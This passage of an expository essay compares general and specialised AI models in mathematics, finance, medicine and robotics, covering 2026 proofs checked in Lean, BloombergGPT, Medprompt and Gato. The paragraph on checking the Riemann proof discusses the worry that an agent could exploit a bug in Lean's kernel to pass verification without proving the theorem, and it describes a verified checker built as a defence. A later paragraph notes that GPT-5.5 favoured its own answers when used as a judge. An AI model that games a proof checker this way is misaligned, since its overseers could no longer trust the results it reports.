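Google DeepMind had also tried the 2024 problems on a system that reasoned in ordinary language, and said only that the results "showed great promise". A year later, general models did better than AlphaProof had. An experimental reasoning model from OpenAI and a version of Gemini called Deep Think each solved five of the six problems in the 2025 IMO and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the time limit. People marked the proofs, since there was no Lean code to check. Google DeepMind acknowledged that it had given Gemini a collection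 of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about olympiad questions, so the preparation was not wholly general.

Specialised provers had improved as well. ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, each proved five problems from the 2025 exam in Lean, with a separate program for geometry. This was the same number as the general models solved. The specialised systems' proofs were guaranteed to be valid at every step, while the general models could take the exam in the form given to contestants. The two designs were also becoming more alike. Hubert and colleagues note that Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 mix explanations in ordinary language with their Lean code.

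The mathematician Daniel Litt thought the gold medals were immensely impressive but a long way from research. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half per problem, whereas good research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, a lack of training data and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles.

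### Research mathematics in 2026

The first sign that general models could get past these obstacles came in February 2026. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a challenge with ten research-level questions that mathematicians chose because the questions were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Within a week, models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

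In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. *Brute intelligence* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that the example "appears like a massive miracle". Lean was hardly needed, because ordinary algebra is enough to confirm such a counterexample. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) still judged the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", but the autumn's results made that judgement outdated.

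The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer checked it.

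OpenAI chose the problem and ran the agents, but how much the agents otherwise relied on human work is disputed. The day before, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced a similar result, found with Alpöge, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) recounts that Buckmaster also accused OpenAI of serious misconduct. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan whose main idea came from elsewhere, which would still take great skill but would be weaker evidence of their originality. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution of their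 own in November.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Humans did little of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) explains that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Lean also played a smaller part than in the other cases, since only about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after their release because of a sign error.

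In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) calls the release a watershed and says AI can now undeniably make groundbreaking contributions in many areas. He also calls the papers "atrociously written", objects to how they credit earlier work and points out that some are wrong. He says they made hardly any progress on the central problems of the Langlands program, a large set of related conjectures that connects number theory with other fields.

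**The Riemann hypothesis.** This conjecture, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this matters because it would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude.

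Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of what he and Claude each did. Alpöge had them combining two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided them to the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

He gives one example out of dozens. An older argument by Stepanov proves a simpler relative of the hypothesis. It depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point, which is hard to find among whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude came to imitate it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry certain highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Claude proposed using √X links for a sum of length X, so a sum of a million terms would have a thousand links. Alpöge's timeline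 runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method, to 16 November. OpenAI's model had apparently supplied a starting point for Claude.

### How people checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

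Verification began with the statement, because a valid proof of the wrong statement would be worthless. Mathlib already contained a version of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that version. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof-checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the full proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks on all 175,187 modules. Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks, but the proof-checking programs determined the results.

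A single checker might not have been enough for the Riemann code. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, including some in Lean's kernel, the small program that all of Lean's verdicts depend on. People began to wonder whether an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent attempt this unless someone asked it to. Even so, he had just written a checker that is itself proved never to accept a false proof, and the community used it on the Riemann code.

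The hypothesis is therefore true, but at first nobody could explain why. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Alpöge expected others to simplify the proof enormously soon. Five days after the announcement, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than 0.5% of the original length. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirms it by computer.

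### From specialised prover to general model

These results could mean that general models have taken over the work of specialised provers and kept the proof checker as a tool. The checker is a conventional program that applies fixed rules and does not learn. AlphaProof's network worked only in Lean, taking in Lean goals and putting out Lean tactics. A general model can work out an argument in ordinary language and then write it in Lean for checking. The theory blog Computational Complexity (2026) remarked in September that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more. Anthropic had formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem the week before, and it "hardly caused a stir".

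General models have more in common with AlphaProof than the use of Lean. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was central to AlphaProof, and reasoning models get the same kind of training. A method once used to build a specialist now gives general models one of their many skills.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, quote Buckmaster as calling the Navier–Stokes affair "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with Move 37, the move with which AlphaGo astonished Go players in 2016. These comparisons convey the shock well enough, but they miss how general the newer models are. Deep Blue and AlphaGo each played a single game, whereas models from the Claude family also write software and search viral DNA.

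The Riemann proof also drew on a great deal of mathematics. Alpöge was astonished at how much the argument contained, and even his short account mentions Fourier analysis and automorphic forms alongside number theory. Hubert and colleagues, by contrast, describe AlphaProof's problems as staying within a fixed library of known concepts. Broad knowledge of mathematics seems to have helped with the Riemann proof, which combined several branches of the subject, but the proof does not show whether models can combine ideas from different subjects.

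It is harder to say how general the winning models are. OpenAI has not released the model behind the 722 manuscripts, and a language model trained on a vast amount of mathematics is also specialised to some extent. A fair test would be to train two networks of the same size, one on everything and the other on mathematics alone, and give them the same open problems. Without such a comparison, the results show that a general model can replace a specialised prover, but not that its knowledge of other subjects made it better at mathematics.

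### The argument from checkable answers

Mathematics may also be a special case, because a proof checker can determine exactly whether any formal proof is correct, usually quickly and with little computation. During training, this supplies millions of rewards without anyone having to judge the work. After training, the checker can discard wrong proofs, so a model that solves only one open problem in eleven is still extremely valuable. A medical model with the same success rate would be useless or worse, because finding out which answers were wrong could harm patients.

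Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, draws the boundary in much the same place. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". Much of science is hard to test in this way. The introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Terence Tao* points out that a correct theory may wait decades or longer for confirmation and may make worse predictions until then, as Copernicus's circular orbits did. Rewarding a machine for accurate predictions could have steered it away from the better theory. Whether AI can invent new concepts in physics is therefore a separate question.

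A more general argument comes from the philosophy of mind. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argues that no single number can measure it. If so, excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming broad ability elsewhere. The same argument answers some critics of AI, because an occasional absurd mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence.

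Mathematics provides some evidence for this reading, because only part of a mathematician's work can be checked by machine. Lean can verify a proof, but it cannot check whether the exposition is clear or whether the right people got credit for earlier ideas. The models did best on the part that a machine can check, and Calegari found OpenAI's papers very poor on exposition and credit.

Other evidence suggests that the checker cannot explain everything. The reasoning models of 2025 won gold without Lean, and more than half of the October manuscripts came without Lean code, so general models can often find correct proofs without a checker, though they may well have learned to do so from checkable problems. A checker also does not supply ideas. It can reject a faulty chain of theta lifts, but a person or a model has to think of the chain. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*,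 says that the systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas" and do far more than carry out arguments that a strong researcher would already understand.

Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann hypothesis also dispels the once reasonable suspicion that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for machines, because people had for decades named the hypothesis in advance as a test.

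The boundary between what can and cannot be tested is also less sharp than the argument requires. Programmers can test software in seconds. Testing a designed protein in a laboratory takes much longer and costs more, but still gives a fairly clear result. A business strategy may take years to judge, and even then nobody can be sure what caused the outcome. If early success depended on easy checking, it should spread first to fields where tests are quick, then more slowly and less reliably as testing gets harder. That would explain why the models succeeded early in mathematics without implying that their ability is limited to it. Only results from other fields can show how far that ability extends.

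### Terence Tao on "general cleverness"

In a December 2025 post, Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, distinguished these achievements from intelligence in a different way. He doubted that current tools could reach anything like genuine AGI but thought that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. He meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by more or less improvised means, such as chance, brute computation or tricks from the training data, with strict checking to filter out the failures. He compared the effect to a magic trick, which can become less impressive once the audience learns how it was done. Tao thought that cleverness and intelligence, which tend to go together in people, are much less closely linked in AI tools.

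Tao's "cleverness" is already general, so the distinction gives little support to the view that AI is a collection of separate tools. It concerns how a system gets its results, as do the objections to counting current models as AGI on performance alone. That makes it hard to test, but the Riemann proof offers a partial test. The first version fits Tao's description fairly well, since it had 17 million lines that no person had read and was trustworthy only because it had been strictly checked. Claude's proposal about the chain of theta lifts fits less well, because there is a reason for it that a number theorist can recognise. Alpöge asks of the length Claude chose, "what else could it be?" The proof also shrank to 76,000 lines in five days, which suggests that it contained a good deal of structure. If mathematicians can eventually draw from it an explanation they can teach, it will be hard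 to argue that Claude found the result by improvised tricks alone.

Since that post, Tao has acknowledged that AI is much more capable, and his criticism has shifted to the conduct of AI companies. In early 2026, the official account of Lean (2026) quoted him as saying that formal verification is what makes large-scale use of AI in mathematics a net gain. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration he had signed with 24 other Fields medallists. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but argue that AI companies harm the subject by treating such problems as benchmarks.

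A month later, Tao's *Math 2.0* (2026) criticised the "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems automatically and called for tools that support mathematical understanding. In a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, quoted by McBurnett, he wanted less prestige for being the first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which means explaining a result and finding its right proof. In these statements Tao no longer disputes that the machines can solve the problems, but he worries about whether people will understand the solutions.

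## Finance and medicine: language models trained for one field against general ones

The specialised provers and the general models in mathematics differed in too many ways to show whether broad training beats narrow training. Finance and medicine offer closer comparisons. In both fields, developers trained language models of ordinary design heavily on the profession's text and reported that they beat general models at its tasks. Other researchers then repeated the comparison with newer general models or stricter methods.

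### BloombergGPT

Bloomberg, which sells financial news and data, had unusually good material for a specialised model because its analysts had been collecting financial documents for decades. For *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) combined 363 billion tokens of company filings, press releases, news and financial web pages with 345 billion tokens of general text, including Wikipedia, books and computer code. They trained a model with 50 billion parameters on most of this mixture. They wanted the model to handle ordinary language too, but specialised it in finance because most of Bloomberg's uses were financial and they believed general models could not replace specialised ones.

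Financial language has its peculiarities. For example, news that a company will cut 10,000 jobs sounds bad, but it may please investors and raise the share price.

On five public financial tasks, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 points out of 100, while three openly available general models averaged between 51.9 and 54.4. One of the three, BLOOM, was trained with more than twice as much computation, though much of that went to languages other than English. The gap was wider on Bloomberg's private tests of whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country, where BloombergGPT scored 62.5 and the best rival 35.8. *FinGPT* (2023) estimates that training BloombergGPT cost about $2.67 million and warns that such a model soon goes out of date as markets change.

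The lead over general models ended the same year. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same five public tasks. They also list small models that other researchers had trained separately for each task. Scores in the table are out of 100. The first four are F1 scores, which combine the share of correct items a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and the last is accuracy.

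| Task | Best of the three older general models | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad news in a sentence | 50 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Good or bad news for a named target | 53 | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 79 | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering questions about earnings reports | 36 | 43 | 76 | 61 |

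GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, by the widest margins in judging single sentences and in answering questions that require arithmetic on financial tables. The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper. They also suspect that GPT-4 won partly because it was larger. They tested only public tasks, so BloombergGPT may have kept an advantage on Bloomberg's private ones.

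The last column shows that a small model trained for a single task beat both large ones at classifying headlines and finding names. But such models can do badly when their training text is unlike the text they are tested on. The one that scored 83 at finding names had trained on agreements very similar to those in the test, and the same kind of model scored only 17 after training on general text.

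### Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4

In medicine the standard test was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM had scored 67.2% on it. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that its successor, Med-PaLM 2, reached 86.5%. But Med-PaLM 2 combined a better general model, new medical training and more elaborate prompting, so the score does not show how much the medical training contributed.

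GPT-4, which had no special medical training, scored 81.4% when researchers gave it five worked examples and then asked the question. At that point the specialist was ahead. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, then tried to get more out of GPT-4 without retraining it. Their method, Medprompt, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each question in a practice set. The software throws away every case in which it reached the wrong answer.
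2. For each new exam question, the software finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them, with their reasoning, in front of it.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer wins.

Medprompt raised GPT-4's score to 90.2%, with about a quarter fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. To guard against tuning the method to the test, Nori and colleagues had set aside a fifth of the questions in each of their nine medical datasets. GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest. The researchers worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, and one of them at OpenAI, so they had an interest in the result. They did not try Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2, though Google's team had used its own method, which made up to 44 calls to the model per question.

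### Medical models against the models they came from

Neither of these comparisons isolates the effect of specialising, because the models came from different companies and differed in size. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by comparing seven openly available medical language models with the general models they were built from. The two models in each pair had the same design and size, and differed only in that one had been trained further on medical text.

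Language models are sensitive to the exact wording and layout of a question, so Jeong and colleagues chose the best of up to 110 combinations of format and examples separately for each model. They counted a difference as real only if it was unlikely to be due to chance. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost both with and without examples, and its scores were fairly low.

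Less careful methods may explain the improvements that the developers of these models reported. When Jeong and colleagues gave the models no examples, chose the format to suit only the medical model and did not account for chance, the medical model's share of wins rose from 9.4% to 70.5%.

A longer version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), covers ten medical models and adds questions about doctors' notes, which are closer to clinical work than exam questions. On the notes questions, medical models given three examples beat their base models in 26.7% of comparisons and lost in 56.7%. Some did much better without examples. The researchers note that two of these had trained on conversations and question sets as well as research articles, while their shared base model had no instruction training.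 The two may have learned more about the expected form of an answer than about medicine. When both models in each pair were trained further on the test tasks, the medical versions had an average advantage of 1.6% on questions of medical knowledge and no significant advantage on the notes.

These models were of modest size and answered questions with fixed answers. Results from a newer family, Google's MedGemma, suggest that medical training can still help. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised the smallest model's MedQA score from 52.4% to 64.1%. However, the training had included other MedQA questions. On a harder set of text questions from a source not used in training, the score rose only from 11.6% to 14.2%.

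### Clinical tools in 2026

By 2026 comparisons had moved from exam questions to products that doctors use. OpenEvidence is a specialised system that answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature. In June, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a comparison of OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI, with general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the general models did better. AI models judged the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and three doctors rated each answer to 100 real questions from doctors without knowing where it came from.

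OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It argued that the general models could have seen the benchmark answers in training, which the journal's reviewers had also pointed out. It also accused the researchers of failing to disclose a conflict of interest, because it had refused their request for access to its system for an in-house product. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures. The objection about leaked answers doesn't apply to the 100 real questions, which two outside experts considered the most convincing part. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, noted that doctors may also have favoured the general models for their fluency.

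A second study from the same month found the opposite. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system had written which. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21.1 points lower than its loss rate. OpenEvidence also led among doctors who had no account with it, but by a smaller margin.

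OpenEvidence was heavily involved in this study too. Its users supplied the questions, and it ran the survey and paid the doctors, though the researchers had no affiliation with it. It invited 12,000 doctors, and 1.2% finished the survey. Feng and colleagues also had the general models judge the same answers, and GPT-5.5 markedly favored its own. That is a reason to give less weight to the part of the NYU study that relied on AI judges.

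Both results could be right, because doctors may already send each tool the questions it handles best. The NYU team took its real questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering for a particular group of users, which may include its sources and presentation as much as any medical training. They do not conclude that general models cannot do this work.

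Two other tests favour general models, with caveats. In *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark designed to keep its cases out of training data, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored highest among the models, but experienced doctors did better. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that MedGemma, a medical model, often came second, while the other medical models did no better than several general ones. It warns against concluding that medical training is useless, because the general models were often newer and larger.

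### Where small specialised models win

Hospitals have a reason to use a specialised model even when a general one knows more: they can run a small open model on their own computers, so patient records never leave the building. MedGemma, for example, comes in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, which anyone can download and retrain.

The MedGemma models also do well on some medical images. The larger version graded photographs of the retina correctly 75.3% of the time, against 27.7% for Google's much bigger general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On microscope images of tissue, it led by 71.6% to 42.7%. Gemini was better at skin conditions (81.0% to 71.7%) and at MedQA (93.9% to 86.2%). MedGemma had an advantage on the retina and tissue tests because it had trained on other images from the same collections. But it also led on chest X-rays from a collection it had never seen, by 49.9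 points to 37.0. Google has since released stronger general models, so the gaps may have narrowed.

Evidence from developers of small medical models is often weaker than this. In its developers' test, GastroGPT, a model for gastroenterology, received an average expert rating of 8.1 out of 10, against 7.0 for the best of three general models. The test used ten simulated patients, and the general models included GPT-4 and Bard, both long outdated.

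### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for expecting general methods to win. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* describes a pattern that recurred over seventy years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while. Then methods based on search and learning overtook them, because computation kept getting cheaper and these methods could use more of it. The lesson was bitter for the researchers because their expertise mattered less than they had hoped.

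Sutton argued against writing experts' rules and concepts into a program, which Bloomberg had not done. BloombergGPT learned from text in the same way as any other language model, only with more of that text about finance, so its defeat is not another example of what Sutton described.

A general model may train on as much text from a field as a specialized model does. Jeong and colleagues note that common general training sets already include articles from PubMed, the main archive of medical research and the main source of training text for most of the medical models they tested. The general half of Bloomberg's training data contained about 24 billion tokens of medical papers and abstracts, compared with 14 billion tokens of company filings in the financial half.

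The best test of Sutton's actual claim here is a small experiment within the Medprompt study. Google had asked clinicians to write worked examples of medical reasoning for Med-PaLM 2. Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 either these examples or ones it had written itself, and changed nothing else. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the experts' reasoning and 86.9% with its own. The experts' reasoning helped less than what the model could generate with more computation, as Sutton would have predicted. However, the model's own reasoning was usable only because people had supplied correct answers to the practice questions.

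AlphaFold fits the same pattern. It improved after its designers removed some of the built-in knowledge of proteins, but it still depended on the archive of solved structures. The retina results show the importance of data even more clearly, since a small model trained on more of the relevant images outperformed a much larger general one. So the evidence supports Sutton's argument against building in expertise, but it gives no reason to think that a general model can do without a field's data.

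### Is a general model many tools in one?

This dependence on data leads to an objection that would hold even if general models outperformed specialised ones on every test. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and educator, writes that progress became piecemeal once developers had used up most of the open web. To teach a model a particular programming language or a niche of finance, a company's researchers find or generate data on that subject, clean it and train the model on it. To teach it to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments in which it can practise a narrow set of tasks. People generalise much further from far less text and practice.

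On this account, GPT-4 might have beaten BloombergGPT simply because OpenAI could afford to build more skills. The general model would then be a collection of specialised tools behind a single interface. Ng does not go that far. He thinks language models are more general than earlier systems and do generalise to a limited degree, and he expects rapid progress to continue.

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT is evidence that a language model's skills are not separate tools, because training one skill can affect others. The developers trained a model to follow instructions using examples that were almost all in English. Afterwards it could also sometimes follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code. It had seen other languages and code earlier, while learning to predict text, but very few of the instruction examples involved them. The evidence was informal,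 and the model sometimes replied in English to a request in another language.

The financial tests support the same conclusion. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, which is not a financial skill, raised its accuracy on questions about company reports from 68.8% to 78.0%. Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4 beat the earlier ChatGPT on nearly every financial task, and took this as a sign that general progress carries over to finance. This comparison is weaker evidence, because OpenAI does not disclose its training data and may have added financial material. Medprompt, which Nori and colleagues developed on medical questions, improved GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 points in fields such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, about as much as in medicine. Medprompt does not train the model, so this result cannot show that learning medicine helps with law, but it suggests that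 the model uses some of the same reasoning ability in both.

Even the failures of medical training count against the idea that a model's skills are separate tools. Several of the models that Jeong and colleagues tested became worse at reading doctors' notes after training on medical text, and *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* mentions forgetting as a possible drawback of specialising. Skills that can damage one another must share some machinery, though this does not guarantee that they will help one another.

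Ng's point about labour still holds. People still choose many of the skills and prepare the material for them, and outsiders cannot tell how much of a commercial model's breadth came without such preparation. Finance and medicine, like mathematics, lack the controlled comparison that would settle this. It is easier to run with robots, because researchers can choose which tasks each machine practises.

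## Robots: one model for many tasks and bodies

In robotics, researchers can train one network on a single task and an identical network on many, then compare how often each succeeds. This can show fairly directly whether learning some tasks helps a general model perform others.

### Positive and negative transfer

Transfer is the effect of training on one task on performance at another. Suppose three identical networks learn to control a robot arm by copying demonstrations. The first gets 100 demonstrations of opening a drawer, the second gets 100 of unscrewing a jar, and the third gets all 200. Their success rates, invented for this example, might be:

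| Training | Opening drawers | Unscrewing jars |
|---|---|---|
| Drawers only | 60% | 5% |
| Jars only | 10% | 50% |
| Both | 72% | 41% |

Adding the jar demonstrations raised success with drawers from 60% to 72%. This is positive transfer, possibly because both tasks involve gripping. Adding the drawer demonstrations lowered success with jars from 50% to 41%, which is negative transfer. The network may be too small to hold both skills, or the robot may pull at the lid when it should twist. If the two skills were entirely separate tools, training on both would have left success at 60% with drawers and 50% with jars.

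Transfer can also speed up learning. The network trained on drawers is nearly useless with jars at first, but it might need only 20 jar demonstrations to reach 50%, while an untrained network needs 100.

### Gato

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single DeepMind network, Gato, on 604 tasks. Gato had 1.2 billion parameters and could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat, control simulated bodies and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

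Gato worked like a language model, so its developers had to turn all these kinds of data into one sequence of tokens:

- Software split text into pieces of words and gave each piece a number from 0 to 31,999.
- It cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and put them in reading order.
- Button presses became whole numbers below 1,024.
- Joint positions and forces went onto a scale from −1 to 1, which the software divided into 1,024 equal steps numbered from 32,000 upwards. A reading of 0.5 became 32,768.

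Each recording listed what the machine observed, followed by the action it took. Gato learned to predict the action, much as a language model predicts the next word. In use, it received part of a successful demonstration, which indicated the task, followed by the current observation. It then produced tokens for the next action, which software converted into a movement or a button press. The next observation was then added to the sequence.

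Gato learned the simulated tasks by imitating recordings of specialised agents trained with reinforcement learning. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the specialist scores 100, it scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games. A network of the same design and size, trained only on Atari, did so at 44 of 51. Gato had spent only about a fifth of its training on Atari, so it may have done worse because of less practice as well as interference from other tasks. Reed and colleagues thought a larger network might do better, but they had kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time.

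To test how well Gato's training prepared it for new tasks, its developers held back four tasks and trained smaller versions of it on different selections of the remaining data. They then trained each version on a limited number of demonstrations of a held-back task. In two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and assembling parts, the version that had trained on all the remaining data did best. Training on text and images alone didn't help with the pole and made assembly harder to learn. It did help with finding apples in a three-dimensional maze, perhaps because the maze looked a little like a photograph. In Atari boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to learn better than any of the others.

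The clearest gain came on the real robot arm. In all of Gato's stacking data, the red block went on top of the blue one. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green instead, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After training on them, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. The comparison may slightly overstate Gato's advantage, because adding simulated demonstrations of the new task had improved its results.

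### The dispute over Gato

Nando de Freitas, who oversaw Gato, claimed that AGI was close and that only scale was missing. Loukides (2022), in *Closer to AGI?*, doubted this. He pointed out that Gato was generally worse than systems built for a single function, and that nobody could say whether an AGI would need thousands of tasks or millions. He expected more from training a broad model further for a particular job, such as writing code.

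Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus also objected. LeCun argued that general intelligence does not exist, since all people are specialised to some extent, and that even human-level AI would need fundamental concepts that no one had found yet. Marcus has long argued that progress requires combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which manipulates explicit rules and concepts.

Gato's experiments place it somewhere between a set of separate skills and a general learner. It learned to stack a blue object on a green one much faster than an untrained network did, which wholly separate skills would not explain. But the gains depended on how similar the new task was to the old ones, and in boxing there were none. Gato also needed retraining on demonstrations of each new task. Its input held only 1,024 tokens, sometimes just a few moments of a task, and early attempts to teach it a new task by including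 a demonstration in the input brought no significant improvement.

*RoboCat* (2023) describes Gato's successor, which learned 250 tasks and could outperform networks trained for one task each, although it was only three to six times as large as one of them. Size did matter, because a smaller version performed worse on the harder simulated tasks.

### Pooling data from many robots

Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from. A laboratory usually records demonstrations on its own robot and trains a model for that robot alone. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. It then retrained two existing Google models on data from nine robot arms.

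The smaller model, RT-1, had 35 million parameters and was designed for robots. The larger one, RT-2, had 55 billion and began as a model trained on images and text from the web. Its developers had taught it to write movements as if they were words, using strings such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", where each number sets one part of the movement. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares RT-2's importance for robotics with that of GPT-3 for language models. The versions of RT-1 and RT-2 trained on pooled data are called RT-1-X and RT-2-X.

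Pooling helped most where data was scarce. On five small datasets, RT-1-X beat the method of the laboratory that had collected the data in four cases, and its average success rate was 50% higher. Where a robot already had plenty of its own data, pooling made the small network worse:

| Robot and place of the test | RT-1, that robot's data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
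| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that RT-1-X was too small to learn well from so much varied data. RT-2-X regained the lost performance, but it differed from RT-1 in size and web training as well as in its robot data, so the table does not show how much pooling the data contributed.

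A better comparison is between RT-2 and RT-2-X, which were the same size and had the same web training. The researchers asked Google's robot to perform skills that appeared only in data from another robot, the WidowX. RT-2, whose robot data came only from Google's robot, succeeded 27.3% of the time, and RT-2-X 75.8%. When they removed the WidowX data from RT-2-X's training data, its success rate fell to 42.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on it. On familiar skills with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, the two models did about equally well (62% and 61%), so the data from other robots added skills but did not make the model better at coping with new surroundings.

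### What web text and images contribute

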